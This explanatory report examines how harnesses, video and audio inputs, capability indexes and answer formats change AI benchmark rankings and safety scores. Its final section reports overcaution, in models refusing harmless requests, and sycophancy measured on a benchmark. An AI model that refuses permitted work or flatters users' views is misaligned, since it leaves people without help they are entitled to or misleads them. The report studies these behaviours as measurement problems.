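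The full set of runs cost more than $47,000. Running about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144 and give an estimated reliability of 0.71. In a check that drew 15 random tasks from each benchmark 500 times, the top model stayed the same in 83% of the draws, and models moved by about four places on average. A sample of this size could sort 54 models into rough groups but could not reliably order models with neighbouring ranks.

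Their adjusted ranking, which tries to remove the effects of harnesses and tasks, put about 89% of pairs of models in the same order as four outside benchmarks, compared with about 73% for a simple average of the leaderboard's scores. The adjusted ranking did better on all four, but three of them shared only six or seven models with the leaderboard, and the advantage was not statistically conclusive on any of them.

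The pooled ranking also relies heavily on CORE-Bench Hard, which separates models best. Removing it lowered the estimated reliability more than removing any other benchmark. A pool of nine benchmarks that separated models as weakly as Online-Mind2Web would be far less useful. A pooled ranking measures broader performance than a single benchmark does, so a company that wants an agent for airline customer service may reasonably care more about τ-bench Airline than about a model's average over olympiad problems and web tasks.

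### A controlled experiment on GAIA

A leaderboard that lacks some combinations of model and harness gives only indirect evidence about how changing the harness affects a model's performance. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran every combination of five models and three harnesses on the same 139 questions. GAIA's questions require an assistant to search the web, read files or run calculations, and each has a short answer that a program can check. Starace preregistered the experiment, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data.

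The three harnesses organise the work differently:

- ReAct runs a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
- Planner-Actor-Rater gives the same model three roles. The planner lists the next steps, the actor carries them out with tools, and the rater accepts the answer or sends it back.
- Planner-then-executor has the model write a full plan without tools. A fresh prompt then gives it the plan to carry out.

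Each system attempted each question three times. The table shows the results for the 86 harder questions (Level 2) and leaves out runs that failed because Anthropic's interface returned an error code that the testing software could not read.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 points |
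| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 points |

A different model comes first in each harness: GPT-5.5 in ReAct, Opus in Planner-Actor-Rater and Gemini in planner-then-executor. Opus's and Gemini's leads are small enough to be chance, but Opus's change relative to GPT-5.5 is large, from 21 points behind in ReAct to 6 points ahead in Planner-Actor-Rater. Haiku comes last in every harness, and even its best score is lower than any other model's worst.

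The 28-point gap for Opus rests on the assumption that runs with interface errors would have succeeded as often as the others. These errors affected only Claude models, mostly in the two planning harnesses. If all the affected runs count as failures, Opus's gap falls to 14 points, and GPT-5.5 leads in Planner-Actor-Rater too. That is the harshest assumption, since some of those runs would probably have succeeded.

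A more serious problem is that the harnesses had different tools. Starace had planned to give all three the same set, but ReAct kept the tools from an existing implementation. It had a web browser instead of the search tool the others used, and it lacked their text editor. A low score in ReAct could therefore come from the single loop, the browser or both. ReAct runs made an average of 22 tool calls at Level 2, compared with 9 and 6 in the other harnesses, perhaps partly because browsing takes more steps than searching.

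Starace acknowledges this flaw and calls the comparison between the two planning harnesses the clean one, since their tools were identical. In that comparison, Opus's scores differ by only 1 point, so nearly all of its 28-point gap involves the harness with different tools. Haiku still scores 26 points higher in Planner-Actor-Rater than in planner-then-executor, while Gemini scores 11 points higher in planner-then-executor. Both differences are statistically clear and they go in opposite directions, which is good evidence that harnesses suit some models more than others even when the tools are the same.

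The flaw also affects one of Starace's main conclusions. Starace rejects the preregistered prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness, because Opus, the strongest Claude model in the test, had the largest gap at Level 2. But Haiku's scores differ by 26 points between the two planning harnesses, Sonnet's by 3 and Opus's by 1, which fits the prediction. Gemini, a strong model, still gained 11 points when its plan changed, so the data do not settle the question.

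GPT-5.5's scores with its best and worst harnesses differed by only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. Even these gaps may be due to chance, since the best of three noisy scores will exceed the worst even if the harnesses are equally good, and Starace found no clear difference between any two harnesses for GPT-5.5 when comparing them directly. The results are also a limited guide to how models perform in normal use, because reasoning was off for every model, contrary to the plan, and the answers to these GAIA questions are public, so models may have seen some of them in training.

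### Other estimates of the harness's share

The model matters much more in some experiments. *MedicalHarness* (2026) tests five models in several harnesses on four kinds of medical task. On average, the model accounts for 58% of the variance in results, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%. Treating the interaction and the differences between runs as error gives a rough reliability of 58 ÷ 88, or 0.66, for one run of each model in one harness. That is about twice the model reliability that Hardy and colleagues estimate for GAIA.

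Part of this contrast may come from the choice of models. On MedMemory, one of the four kinds of task, the harness accounts for 0.64 times as much variance as the model when all five models are included, but 1.45 times as much when only the three main models are included.

The harness also affects some models more than others. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office-style tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeds on 92.3% of tasks in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1's scores stay within one point across all the harnesses. A comparison that ran both models in Codex would therefore reflect GLM's usual performance much better than Opus's.

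A tester who can use only one harness could choose one that suits all the models about equally. *When Agents Fail* measures fit by comparing each model's result in a harness with the same model's result in its best harness. Of the harnesses it tests, OpenCode comes closest overall to the models' best results, and the gap is similar for all three models. It is therefore a reasonable shared choice for those three, though it might not suit a new model as well.

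Researchers need repeated runs to tell a harness effect from luck. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found that changing the harness in software repair altered about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same harness, except in particular pairings. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard contains few exact repeats, so Hardy and colleagues could not separate luck from cases where a harness helps a particular model on a particular task.

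### When the harness does the model's work

A harness can also hide real differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in ComtradeBench, a benchmark that imitates collecting trade statistics. An agent must fetch every page of records from a simulated data service, remove duplicates and rows of totals, retry after faults and submit the result.

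In the original harness, ordinary program code did nearly all of the work, and the model only filled in a few details, such as which query to run. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script that used no language model scored 96.8.

The grader was also faulty because it checked the submission's format and the agent's own account of its work but never compared the records with the correct ones. An invented set of records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set.

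To separate the two problems, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran seven models five times in each of two harnesses on a task with duplicate records. The minimal harness left every decision to the model, including when to retry and what to submit. They scored each submission with both the original grader and a new one that compared the records with the right answer.

In the original harness, all seven models submitted identical data, so even a perfect grader would give them the same score. Each model scored 0.987 with the original grader and 1.000 with the new one. The table shows their scores in the minimal harness.

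| Model | Original grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |

The original grader did not distinguish correctly between the models here. It gave GPT-5 a lower score than Sonnet although both got every record right, and it gave Llama more than half the marks for submissions with no correct records. Only the minimal harness with the new grader showed which models could do the task.

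In the formula, the original harness reduced V(model) to zero, so the model ranking had no reliability, and repeating the test could not change that. The scores were perfectly consistent but contained no information about the models. The tie is still accurate, and it is useful to a buyer who plans to use the original harness, because they can choose the cheapest model or do without one.

The minimal harness is not neutral either, because it requires a model to write out the whole cleaned set of records. Llama collected about 83% of the records in an intermediate harness that handled the paging and the final file, but it submitted nothing usable in the minimal one. Its score of zero may therefore be due more to trouble submitting the records than to poor decisions during the task. The researchers had to drop one task because its 750 rows were too many for a single submission, so every model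 scored low. A harness that does too little can also hide differences between models by making them all fail.

The researchers also ran eight models on five tasks, ten times each, using the minimal harness and the new grader. GPT-5 had a slightly higher average than Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.930 versus 0.924), but its worst run scored 0, while Haiku's worst scored 0.787. A user who can't check every result might therefore prefer Haiku.

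These results come from one synthetic benchmark, and few harnesses can do as much of the work as this one did. The same researchers ran a smaller test on τ-bench, whose grader checks the actual outcome. They ran three models in its four standard harnesses on 15 tasks each. Changing the harness moved one model's score by as much as 27 points, and GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one harness but came last in another. However, 27 points is only four of 15 tasks, and each model attempted each task once, so luck could explain much of the change.

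Testers can check whether a harness masks differences between models by listing the decisions the benchmark is meant to measure and confirming that the harness leaves them to the model. They can also run a simple script in the model's place. If the script scores almost as well as the best models, as it did on ComtradeBench, the benchmark needs a different harness before anyone uses it to rank models.

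## Video questions for models that cannot all watch video

A harness also controls which video and audio inputs a model receives. On a video test, one model may receive one frame for every second of video, along with the soundtrack. Another may receive 50 frames and the subtitles. A text-only model can't use any of the frames. Anyone ranking all three needs a rule for comparing them.

*Video-MME* (2025) is a widely used test of video understanding, with videos lasting from 11 seconds to an hour. In its first results, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 75% accuracy and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 71.9%. *Video-MME-v2* (Fu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is a harder successor with 800 videos and 3,200 questions, each with eight answer options. The videos average 10.4 minutes, and the questions range from reading a house number to working out why a character faked their own death.

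Each video has four related questions, which the benchmark scores as a group. In some groups, the score is the square of the share answered correctly, so three right answers out of four earn 56% instead of 75%. In others, the questions are steps in one line of reasoning, and answers after the first mistake earn nothing. In April 2026, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of any model, at 49.4, while human experts scored 90.7. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so these results are more useful for showing how inputs affect scores than which model leads now.

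### How a video reaches a model

A model usually receives a video as a series of still pictures, called frames. Some companies' interfaces accept a whole video and extract the frames, often one per second, and some of their models can also process the sound. For other models, the tester's harness extracts a fixed number of frames and sends them as images. The tester can add the speech as subtitles or a transcript. For a model that can't process images, a person or another model has to describe the frames in words.

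Each frame takes up part of the model's context, the amount of input it can process at once. If a frame used 250 tokens, 50 frames would use 12,500 and 512 would use 128,000. Sharper frames usually need more tokens, so a tester with a fixed limit may have to choose between many blurry frames and a few sharp ones.

Fu and colleagues ran every model at its recommended settings, so the models received very different inputs. The intervals in this table are for a video of average length.

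| Model | Frames | Time between frames | Source of speech | Score with speech | Score with pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 per second | 1 second | Soundtrack | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 512 | 1.2 seconds | Subtitles or transcript | 39.1 | 30.3 |
| MiMo-v2-Omni | 1 per second | 1 second | Soundtrack | 38.6 | 29.9 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 12.5 seconds | Subtitles or transcript | 37.0 | 26.4 |
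| Kimi K2.5 | 64 | 9.8 seconds | Subtitles or transcript | 36.1 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64 | 9.8 seconds | Subtitles or transcript | 30.6 | 20.7 |

Suppose a man in one of these videos does 30 push-ups in a minute. Gemini would get 60 frames, two for each push-up, but GPT-5 would get about five and could not count the push-ups. The benchmark's instructions reduce this problem by telling question writers to avoid actions too fast to capture at a low sampling rate.

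GPT-5 received only 50 frames because of a limit in OpenAI's interface. For Gemini, Fu and colleagues compressed the frames to fit a limit they report as "60M". If that means 60 megabytes per video, each frame of a 10-minute video could be about 100 kilobytes, but each frame of a 20-minute video only about 50. Gemini would then receive longer videos in lower quality. The results table lists how many frames each model received but not their resolution, so readers can't tell how much picture quality affected the scores.

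### Adding more frames

Fu and colleagues ran several of Alibaba's open Qwen models with both 64 and 512 frames. These are the scores with reasoning turned on.

| Model | With subtitles: 64 frames | With subtitles: 512 frames | Pictures only: 64 frames | Pictures only: 512 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 30.6 | 39.1 | 20.7 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 26.7 | 25.1 | 16.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25.8 | 23.9 | 15.6 | 12.2 |
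| Qwen3.5-27B | 29.6 | 31.4 | 17.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.2 | 26.2 | 13.7 | 19.5 |

With subtitles, the largest Qwen model gained 8.5 points when it was given 512 frames instead of 64, which moved it from 6.4 points behind GPT-5 to 2.1 points ahead. The comparison at 64 frames is closer to equal, since GPT-5 had 50. The higher score shows what Qwen can do with more frames, but these results don't show how much GPT-5 would have gained from them.

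Two of the models did worse with more frames. Chance could explain a drop of a point or two on 800 videos, but the contrast between the 122B and 9B models is too large to dismiss. With pictures only, the 122B model leads the 9B model by 2.6 points at 64 frames and trails it by 5.5 at 512. Which model scores higher therefore depends on the number of frames, even when both get the same number. Fu and colleagues link the largest model's gain to its ability to handle long inputs. A model that is worse at this may miss the few frames that matter among hundreds of others.

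Testers could run each model at several frame counts and publish all the scores. Readers could then compare models at the same frame count or by their best scores.

### Soundtrack or subtitles

Access to speech also raises scores substantially. The soundtrack added 11.2 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score and 8.7 to Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Omni's. Subtitles or a transcript added 10.6 points for GPT-5 and 8.8 for Kimi K2.5. Including speech can therefore change the order of models with similar scores. GPT-5 leads Kimi by 0.9 points with speech and trails it by 0.9 without, though both gaps could be due to chance.

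Fu and colleagues suggest that real sound gives a model information that subtitles lack, such as tone of voice. Gemini's results on the easiest of the benchmark's three levels, which includes questions about sounds, support this. The soundtrack added 20.8 points for Gemini, whereas subtitles added 12.3 for GPT-5 and 13.8 for Kimi. But the soundtrack added only 13.9 for MiMo, so the advantage may come from Gemini itself. A better test would be to run Gemini with the soundtrack, with subtitles, and with both.

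The benefit of reasoning also depends on the input. Turning reasoning on raised the 122B Qwen model's score by 5.8 points with subtitles and 3.8 without. For the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, it raised the score by 1.5 points with subtitles and lowered it by 0.6 without. A leaderboard therefore needs to state whether models had subtitles, even if they all had the same frames. Epoch AI's *Video-MME*, a guide to the original benchmark, uses accuracy without subtitles as its main figure, so a model that depends heavily on speech will look weaker there than on a leaderboard that provides subtitles.

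### Scoring a model that takes no video

Every model in these comparisons can at least process pictures. Suppose a test has equal numbers of text and video questions. Model A scores 80 on text and 60 on video, model B scores 85 on text but can't process video, and model C scores 70 on text and 75 on video. The testers could give B a zero for video, leave the video questions out of B's average, compare all three models only on the text questions, give B written captions of the videos, or publish separate rankings. With captions, B scores 56 on the video questions.

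| Rule | Model A | Model B | Model C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count missing video as zero | 70 | 42.5 | 72.5 | C, A, B |
| Average what each model took | 70 | 85 | 72.5 | B, C, A |
| Compare only shared questions | 80 | 85 | 70 | B, A, C |
| Give B captions | 70 | 70.5 | 72.5 | C, B, A |
| Publish separate boards | Text 80, video 60 | Text 85, no video score | Text 70, video 75 | Text: B, A, C. Video: C, A |

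B can come first, second or last although none of the models has changed.

A zero is fair if the buyer needs the system to answer questions about video, because B can't do that part of the job. B would also score close to zero on *Video-MME-v2* if it answered without the videos. Fu and colleagues removed questions that Gemini 3 Pro could answer from the text alone. A model that guessed would get one question in eight right, which would give it about 4% under the squared scoring rule. However, the zero makes B look weak overall even though it has the best text score. The result also depends on the mix of questions. If 90% were text, the averages would be 78 for A, 76.5 for B and 70.5 for C, so C would fall from first to last.

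Averaging each model's scores over only the questions it took is the worst of these rules, because skipping a weak modality raises the average. If A's developer turned off video, A's average would rise from 70 to 80 and it would overtake C. Comparing models only on shared questions removes this incentive and ranks them accurately on text, as the text-only subset of Humanity's Last Exam does for models that can't process images. But it leaves out video, C's best modality, so it doesn't rank the models on video or general ability.

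With captions, B moves half a point ahead of A. Some of B's 56 points reflect the caption writer's work, and A was tested without captions. If the same captions raised A's video score from 60 to 62, A would average 71 and move back ahead of B. Testers who offer captions should therefore try them on every model.

Separate leaderboards show a buyer which model is best at each kind of task and leave model B's video score blank, but they give no overall winner. They are the best default when readers have different needs. A video leaderboard still needs to list the frames and sound each model received.

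### Accommodations and modifications

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which the American Educational Research Association (AERA) publishes with two other associations, distinguishes two kinds of changes to a test. Accommodations leave the skill being measured intact, so scores remain comparable with ordinary ones, while modifications change the skill, so scores may not be comparable. The three associations named a committee in 2024 to revise the standards (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024).

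The same change can be an accommodation or a modification, depending on the test. Lovett (2023), in *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, gives the example of a student with a severe visual impairment who has a history exam read aloud. The exam still measures knowledge of history. But reading aloud a test of reading is a modification, according to *Testing Accommodations Versus Testing Modifications*, guidance from NASET, a special education teachers' association. Allowing a calculator on a test of calculation is also a modification.

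Lovett explains the difference in terms of target skills, which the test should measure, and access skills, which a person needs only in order to take it. Accommodations should make up for missing access skills but not for missing target skills. This is close to Millière and Rathkopf's rule for incidental demands on language models. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a reference work for the field, notes that testers increasingly regard accessibility as a key part of fairness.

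Some questions in *Video-MME-v2* are about the content of a lecture. If the answer is in what the lecturer says, a transcript is an accommodation, because it gives a model that can't process audio the information it needs without doing the reasoning for it. Other questions ask what appears on screen when a particular sound occurs. A plain transcript leaves out most sounds and may not show when anything happened, so a model that relies on it has a different and perhaps impossible task.

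Captions that describe pictures are harder to justify. If a question asks how many push-ups a man does, a caption that includes the number gives the model the answer, while "a man exercises" doesn't give it enough information. The person or model writing the captions has to notice the important details, which is much of what a video test measures, so captions are usually a modification. They could be an accommodation if the target skill were reasoning about a plot and the captions described each scene without explaining it.

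Lovett warns that it is often unclear in practice whether a change keeps scores comparable, and treats this as an empirical question. One of five questions that S. E. Phillips proposed in 1994 is whether the change also helps people who don't need it. If extra time raises the scores of students with a disability but hardly affects anyone else's, it probably removes a barrier. If it helps everyone, the testers should ask whether the test is meant to measure speed, and if it isn't, consider giving everyone more time.

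Testers can apply the same check to subtitles by giving them to models that can already hear. If Gemini scored no higher with subtitles and the soundtrack than with the soundtrack alone, the subtitles would probably do little for the other models beyond replacing the audio they can't hear. If it scored several points higher, the subtitles would also make the speech easier to follow, and every model should have them.

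The comparison with students has limits. Schools have to assess students with disabilities, whereas testers can leave a text-only model off a video leaderboard. Testers can also label a model's score "with captions" without harm. Lovett calls such labels a problematic solution for people. One obvious reason is that they can reveal a disability, and a model has no comparable privacy to lose.

### A speech recogniser among the audio models

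The main ranking in *AHELM* (2025), a benchmark from Stanford University and two partners, includes 14 models that process sound directly and three simple systems that first convert it to text. In each simple system, a speech recogniser writes a transcript and GPT-4o answers from it without receiving the recording.

All 17 entrants got the same instructions and one try at each task. The tasks covered ten areas, including reasoning about conversations, detecting emotion, and recognising speech in noise. The researchers ranked entrants by how often each beat a randomly chosen rival, averaged over the tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the runs, which ended in June 2025. The best simple system came sixth and beat nine of the 14 audio models.

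Part of the reason is that dedicated recognisers transcribe speech very well. The three simple systems came second, third and fifth at coping with noise. Some audio models also lost points for reasons unrelated to how well they recognised speech. When told to give only a transcript, Qwen2-Audio sometimes put "The speech is in English, saying" before the correct words. A buyer would care about this failure to follow instructions.

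The simple systems also did well because many of the tests require little beyond the words. On MELD, where the task is to name the speaker's emotion in clips from the sitcom *Friends*, the simple systems did best of all. This suggests that the words are usually enough to identify the emotion. They ranked in the lower half on MUStARD, where the task is to detect sarcasm, probably because sarcasm depends more on tone. They also did badly at identifying music, since a transcript leaves it out.

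Sixth place is fair as a comparison of systems. A company that wants to answer questions about recorded phone calls could reasonably choose a recogniser with GPT-4o over most of the audio models. But the ranking doesn't show that GPT-4o understands sound better than nine audio models, because GPT-4o received no audio. The ranking also depends on the mix of tests, and a benchmark with more music and fewer conversations would rank the simple systems lower.

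Entering such systems also helps to check the benchmark. *AHELM* concludes from the MELD results that some of its tests may need improvement to measure understanding of tone. Running a simple script in place of a model exposed the problem with ComtradeBench's harness in a similar way. As the same kind of check, a video benchmark could include a text model that receives only the subtitles. Any questions that model answered well would be weak tests of whether a system can watch video.

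### Capability indexes that pool different tests

A statistical index may seem to solve the problem, because it can compare models that took different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses models that took several of the same tests to work out how hard each test is, then gives each model one number for its general capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

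expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

If B took only easy tests and C took only hard ones, a plain average would favour B, but the index would account for the tests' difficulty. Most combinations of model and test are missing from this kind of data. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted an earlier version of the index to 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations.

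But the index treats a test the model can't take the same as one that nobody ran. Suppose the text test in the invented example has a difficulty of 140, the video test has a difficulty of 145, and both have a slope of 0.1. B's 85% on text implies a capability of about 157, and the formula then predicts that B would score 77% on video, which it can't watch. A's two scores imply capabilities of about 154 and 149, with an average of 151, and C's imply 148 and 156, with an average of 152. The index would therefore rank the models roughly B, C, A, the same order as averaging each model's available scores. The real index requires at least four usable scores per model, but four text tests would give B the same advantage.

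The prediction for B fails because the formula assumes that one number can describe everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't strictly true, but find that the number predicts most benchmark scores fairly well. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between benchmark scores and the index, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96, though each benchmark contributes to the index and so partly correlates with itself.

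The single index predicts performance less well in some areas, including vision. Ho and colleagues found that Gemini models did better than the index predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for a second pattern in the scores after accounting for general capability. Models that ranked high on this pattern tended to be good at agent tasks and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and Video-MME had one of the largest negative weights. The pattern was only borderline significant. The analysis also filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, so a model that can't take video could still be given a video score.

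Differences in how testers ran the models also affect the index. Ho and colleagues note that the scores they took from outside sources generally did not come from the same harness for every model. If one model's video score came from 50 frames and another's from 512, the formula would count any resulting gap in scores as a difference in capability.

An index for a single subject avoids B's problem. Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and its *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows that they can reveal strengths and weaknesses that can't be seen in the general index. Epoch AI normally gives a model a score in a subject only if it has results between 5% and 95% on at least two of that subject's benchmarks. Under the same rule, a video index would rank C and A if they had taken enough video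 tests, and would leave B out.

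## Do safety scores survive a change of harness

The safety scores that companies publish for their models usually come from sending questions straight to the model, but many products run the model inside a harness. David Gringras of Harvard University tested whether a harness changes the scores. In the October 2026 version of *Safety Under Scaffolding*, six models answered the same questions directly and through three harnesses, and Gringras analysed 60,112 of the answers. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2. Gringras preregistered the main hypotheses and analysis.

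### Three harnesses and four benchmarks

With direct access, the model gets the instructions and the question in a single call. The harnesses add steps:

- ReAct is the loop of reasoning and tool use that Starace also tested, limited here to five rounds and three tools: a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the question's own text.
- The multi-agent harness sends the model's first answer to a critic, which is the same model with instructions to look for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content. The model may then revise its answer once.
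- Map-reduce has the model split the question into smaller ones. Separate calls to the model, called workers, each answer one of these, and a final call, the reducer, turns their answers into one.

Each benchmark has its own definition of a safe answer.

| Benchmark | Questions | What counts as safe | Score with direct access |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 800 | Choosing the person the passage points to, or "unknown" if the passage doesn't say | 90.8% |
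| TruthfulQA | 817 | Choosing the true answer over common misconceptions | 83.5% |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 500 | Answering 375 harmless requests and refusing 125 harmful ones | 74.5% |
| Sycophancy | 500 | Choosing an opinion that goes against the user's stated views | 33.8% |

Some of these definitions are debatable. TruthfulQA tests knowledge as much as safety, and a model that shares the user's opinion counts as sycophantic even if the user didn't influence it. The sycophancy results cover only five models, because Gringras found that an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had answered those questions in place of Gemini 3 Pro.

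### The 2-point margin

A study that finds no significant difference may be too small to detect one. Suppose a short test estimates that a harness lowers safety by 1 point, with an interval from 11 points lower to 9 points higher. The difference is not significant, but the harness could still lower safety substantially.

An equivalence test requires evidence that two conditions are similar, not just a lack of evidence that they differ. The tester decides in advance how large a difference would matter, and calls the conditions equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. Gringras set the margin at 2 points in either direction, as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model.

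Averaged over the four benchmarks, the models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time with direct access, 75.1% in ReAct and 75.0% in the multi-agent harness. The interval for the drop from direct access is 0.3 to 1.2 points for ReAct and 0.3 to 1.4 points for multi-agent, so both harnesses pass the test. Both probably lower the average slightly, but by too little to matter. Map-reduce scored 68.6%, which is 7.3 points below direct access, or one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

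The ReAct result is less surprising given that the harness calls the model a second time only if the model uses a tool, which happened in about a quarter of the runs. In the rest, ReAct amounted to a single call with a longer prompt.

The averages also conceal larger changes on individual benchmarks. In this table, an asterisk marks the changes that pass the equivalence test.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
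|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2* | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6* | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5* | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3* | +2.1 | +0.2 |

Only four of the 12 changes pass. The multi-agent harness is equivalent to direct access on average because its loss on BBQ, a bias benchmark, roughly cancels its gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy. That average offers little reassurance to a company that cares mainly about bias.

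The loss on BBQ probably comes from the critic's instructions to look for bias. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on passages that said who had done something, and rose slightly on passages that didn't. BBQ counts an unnecessary "unknown" answer as unsafe, although many people would call it overcautious.

A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. It used four calls per question and changed only the wording of the review instructions. Neutral wording moved BBQ scores by less than 4 points. Telling the models to search aggressively for bias lowered all six models' scores, by 2 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. Telling them to search for misconceptions raised all six models' scores on TruthfulQA. A few sentences in a harness's prompt can therefore affect scores more than the number of calls it makes.

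### How map-reduce loses the answer options

In an invented example in the style of BBQ, a passage says that Robert and Margaret both took a driving test and that one of them failed. The question is who failed, and the options are Robert, Margaret and "not enough information".

The model first splits the task, perhaps into "What does the passage say about the test?" and "Who is more likely to have failed?" A worker then receives only the second question, which differs from the one on the test because it doesn't offer "not enough information" as an answer. Without that option, and possibly without the passage, the worker names Margaret. The reducer has the original question and all three options, but it also has the worker's answer and may adopt it.

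Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs to see where the answer options went. Signs of them appeared in 75 of the 150 questions the model had to split, but in only 8 of the 423 worker prompts. On BBQ questions whose passage doesn't give the answer, DeepSeek's rate of biased choices rose from 2.7% with direct access to 28.9% under map-reduce.

If missing options cause the loss, restoring them should reverse it. Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them, and ran five models on 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA questions.

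| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models combined, map-reduce lost 173 safe answers, and the options recovered 103 of them, or about 60%. The added note may also have helped, so the options alone could account for less than that.

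Missing options can't explain the whole drop, because models that received unsplit BBQ questions without the options scored 99.2% in another of the study's experiments. Workers also don't receive the rest of the question. LangChain, a toolkit for building AI products, offers a map-reduce harness that also gives each worker the original question. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 4 points in that harness and 28 in Gringras's version. Longer reasoning does not seem to be the cause, since the models' scores stayed about the same or rose slightly when they were asked to reason at length about unsplit questions.

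A company that ran multiple-choice questions through this harness would get worse answers. But customers rarely ask an assistant multiple-choice questions, so the 7.3 points are a poor guide to how the harness would handle their requests. XSTest and OR-Bench are closer to ordinary use because their requests have no answer options for the harness to lose. Map-reduce raised the score on these benchmarks, partly because GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 37% of harmless requests instead of 57%. But Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful requests, 83% instead of 94%. The higher score doesn't show this second change, which a company might well care about more.

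### Multiple choice against open-ended answers

Because of the missing options, Gringras tested the effect of answer format on its own. Five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The questions included two controls that do not measure safety, one on facts about AI and the other from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The differences in the table come from unrounded scores.

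| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the safety benchmarks, the open-ended scores are about 5 to 20 points higher than the multiple-choice scores. The scoring changed along with the format, so this gap doesn't show that models are safer when they answer freely. A program scored the multiple-choice answers by extracting the letter, while another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the open-ended ones using separate instructions for each benchmark. A model may be less likely to flatter the user when it can't see a flattering option, but the judge may also accept a vague answer that matches none of the multiple-choice options.

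General leniency by the judge is unlikely to explain the higher open-ended scores, because it should have raised scores on the MMLU control too, and those fell. The judge could still have been lenient on particular benchmarks. The control with facts about AI has only ten questions, and its interval runs from −16 to +15 points. Some MMLU questions also make little sense without their answer options. People who didn't know the format or the model could settle much of this by rescoring the answers, but Gringras has not yet had that done.

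The study's own history shows how much scoring matters. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post about an earlier version, Gringras reported a difference of 16.2 points on BBQ. The open-ended score has not changed since then, but the multiple-choice score was revised from 83.0% to 94.3%, which removed about 70% of the difference. In a side test, a program that looked for the answer letter mistook the pronoun "I" for option I, which produced a false gap of 48 points between two harnesses.

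Format can also change which model looks safest. On the 70 sycophancy questions in this experiment, GPT-5.2 leads Opus by 15 points in multiple choice and trails it by 15 in open-ended form. But 70 questions is a small sample, and on the full set of 500, Opus leads in multiple choice too.

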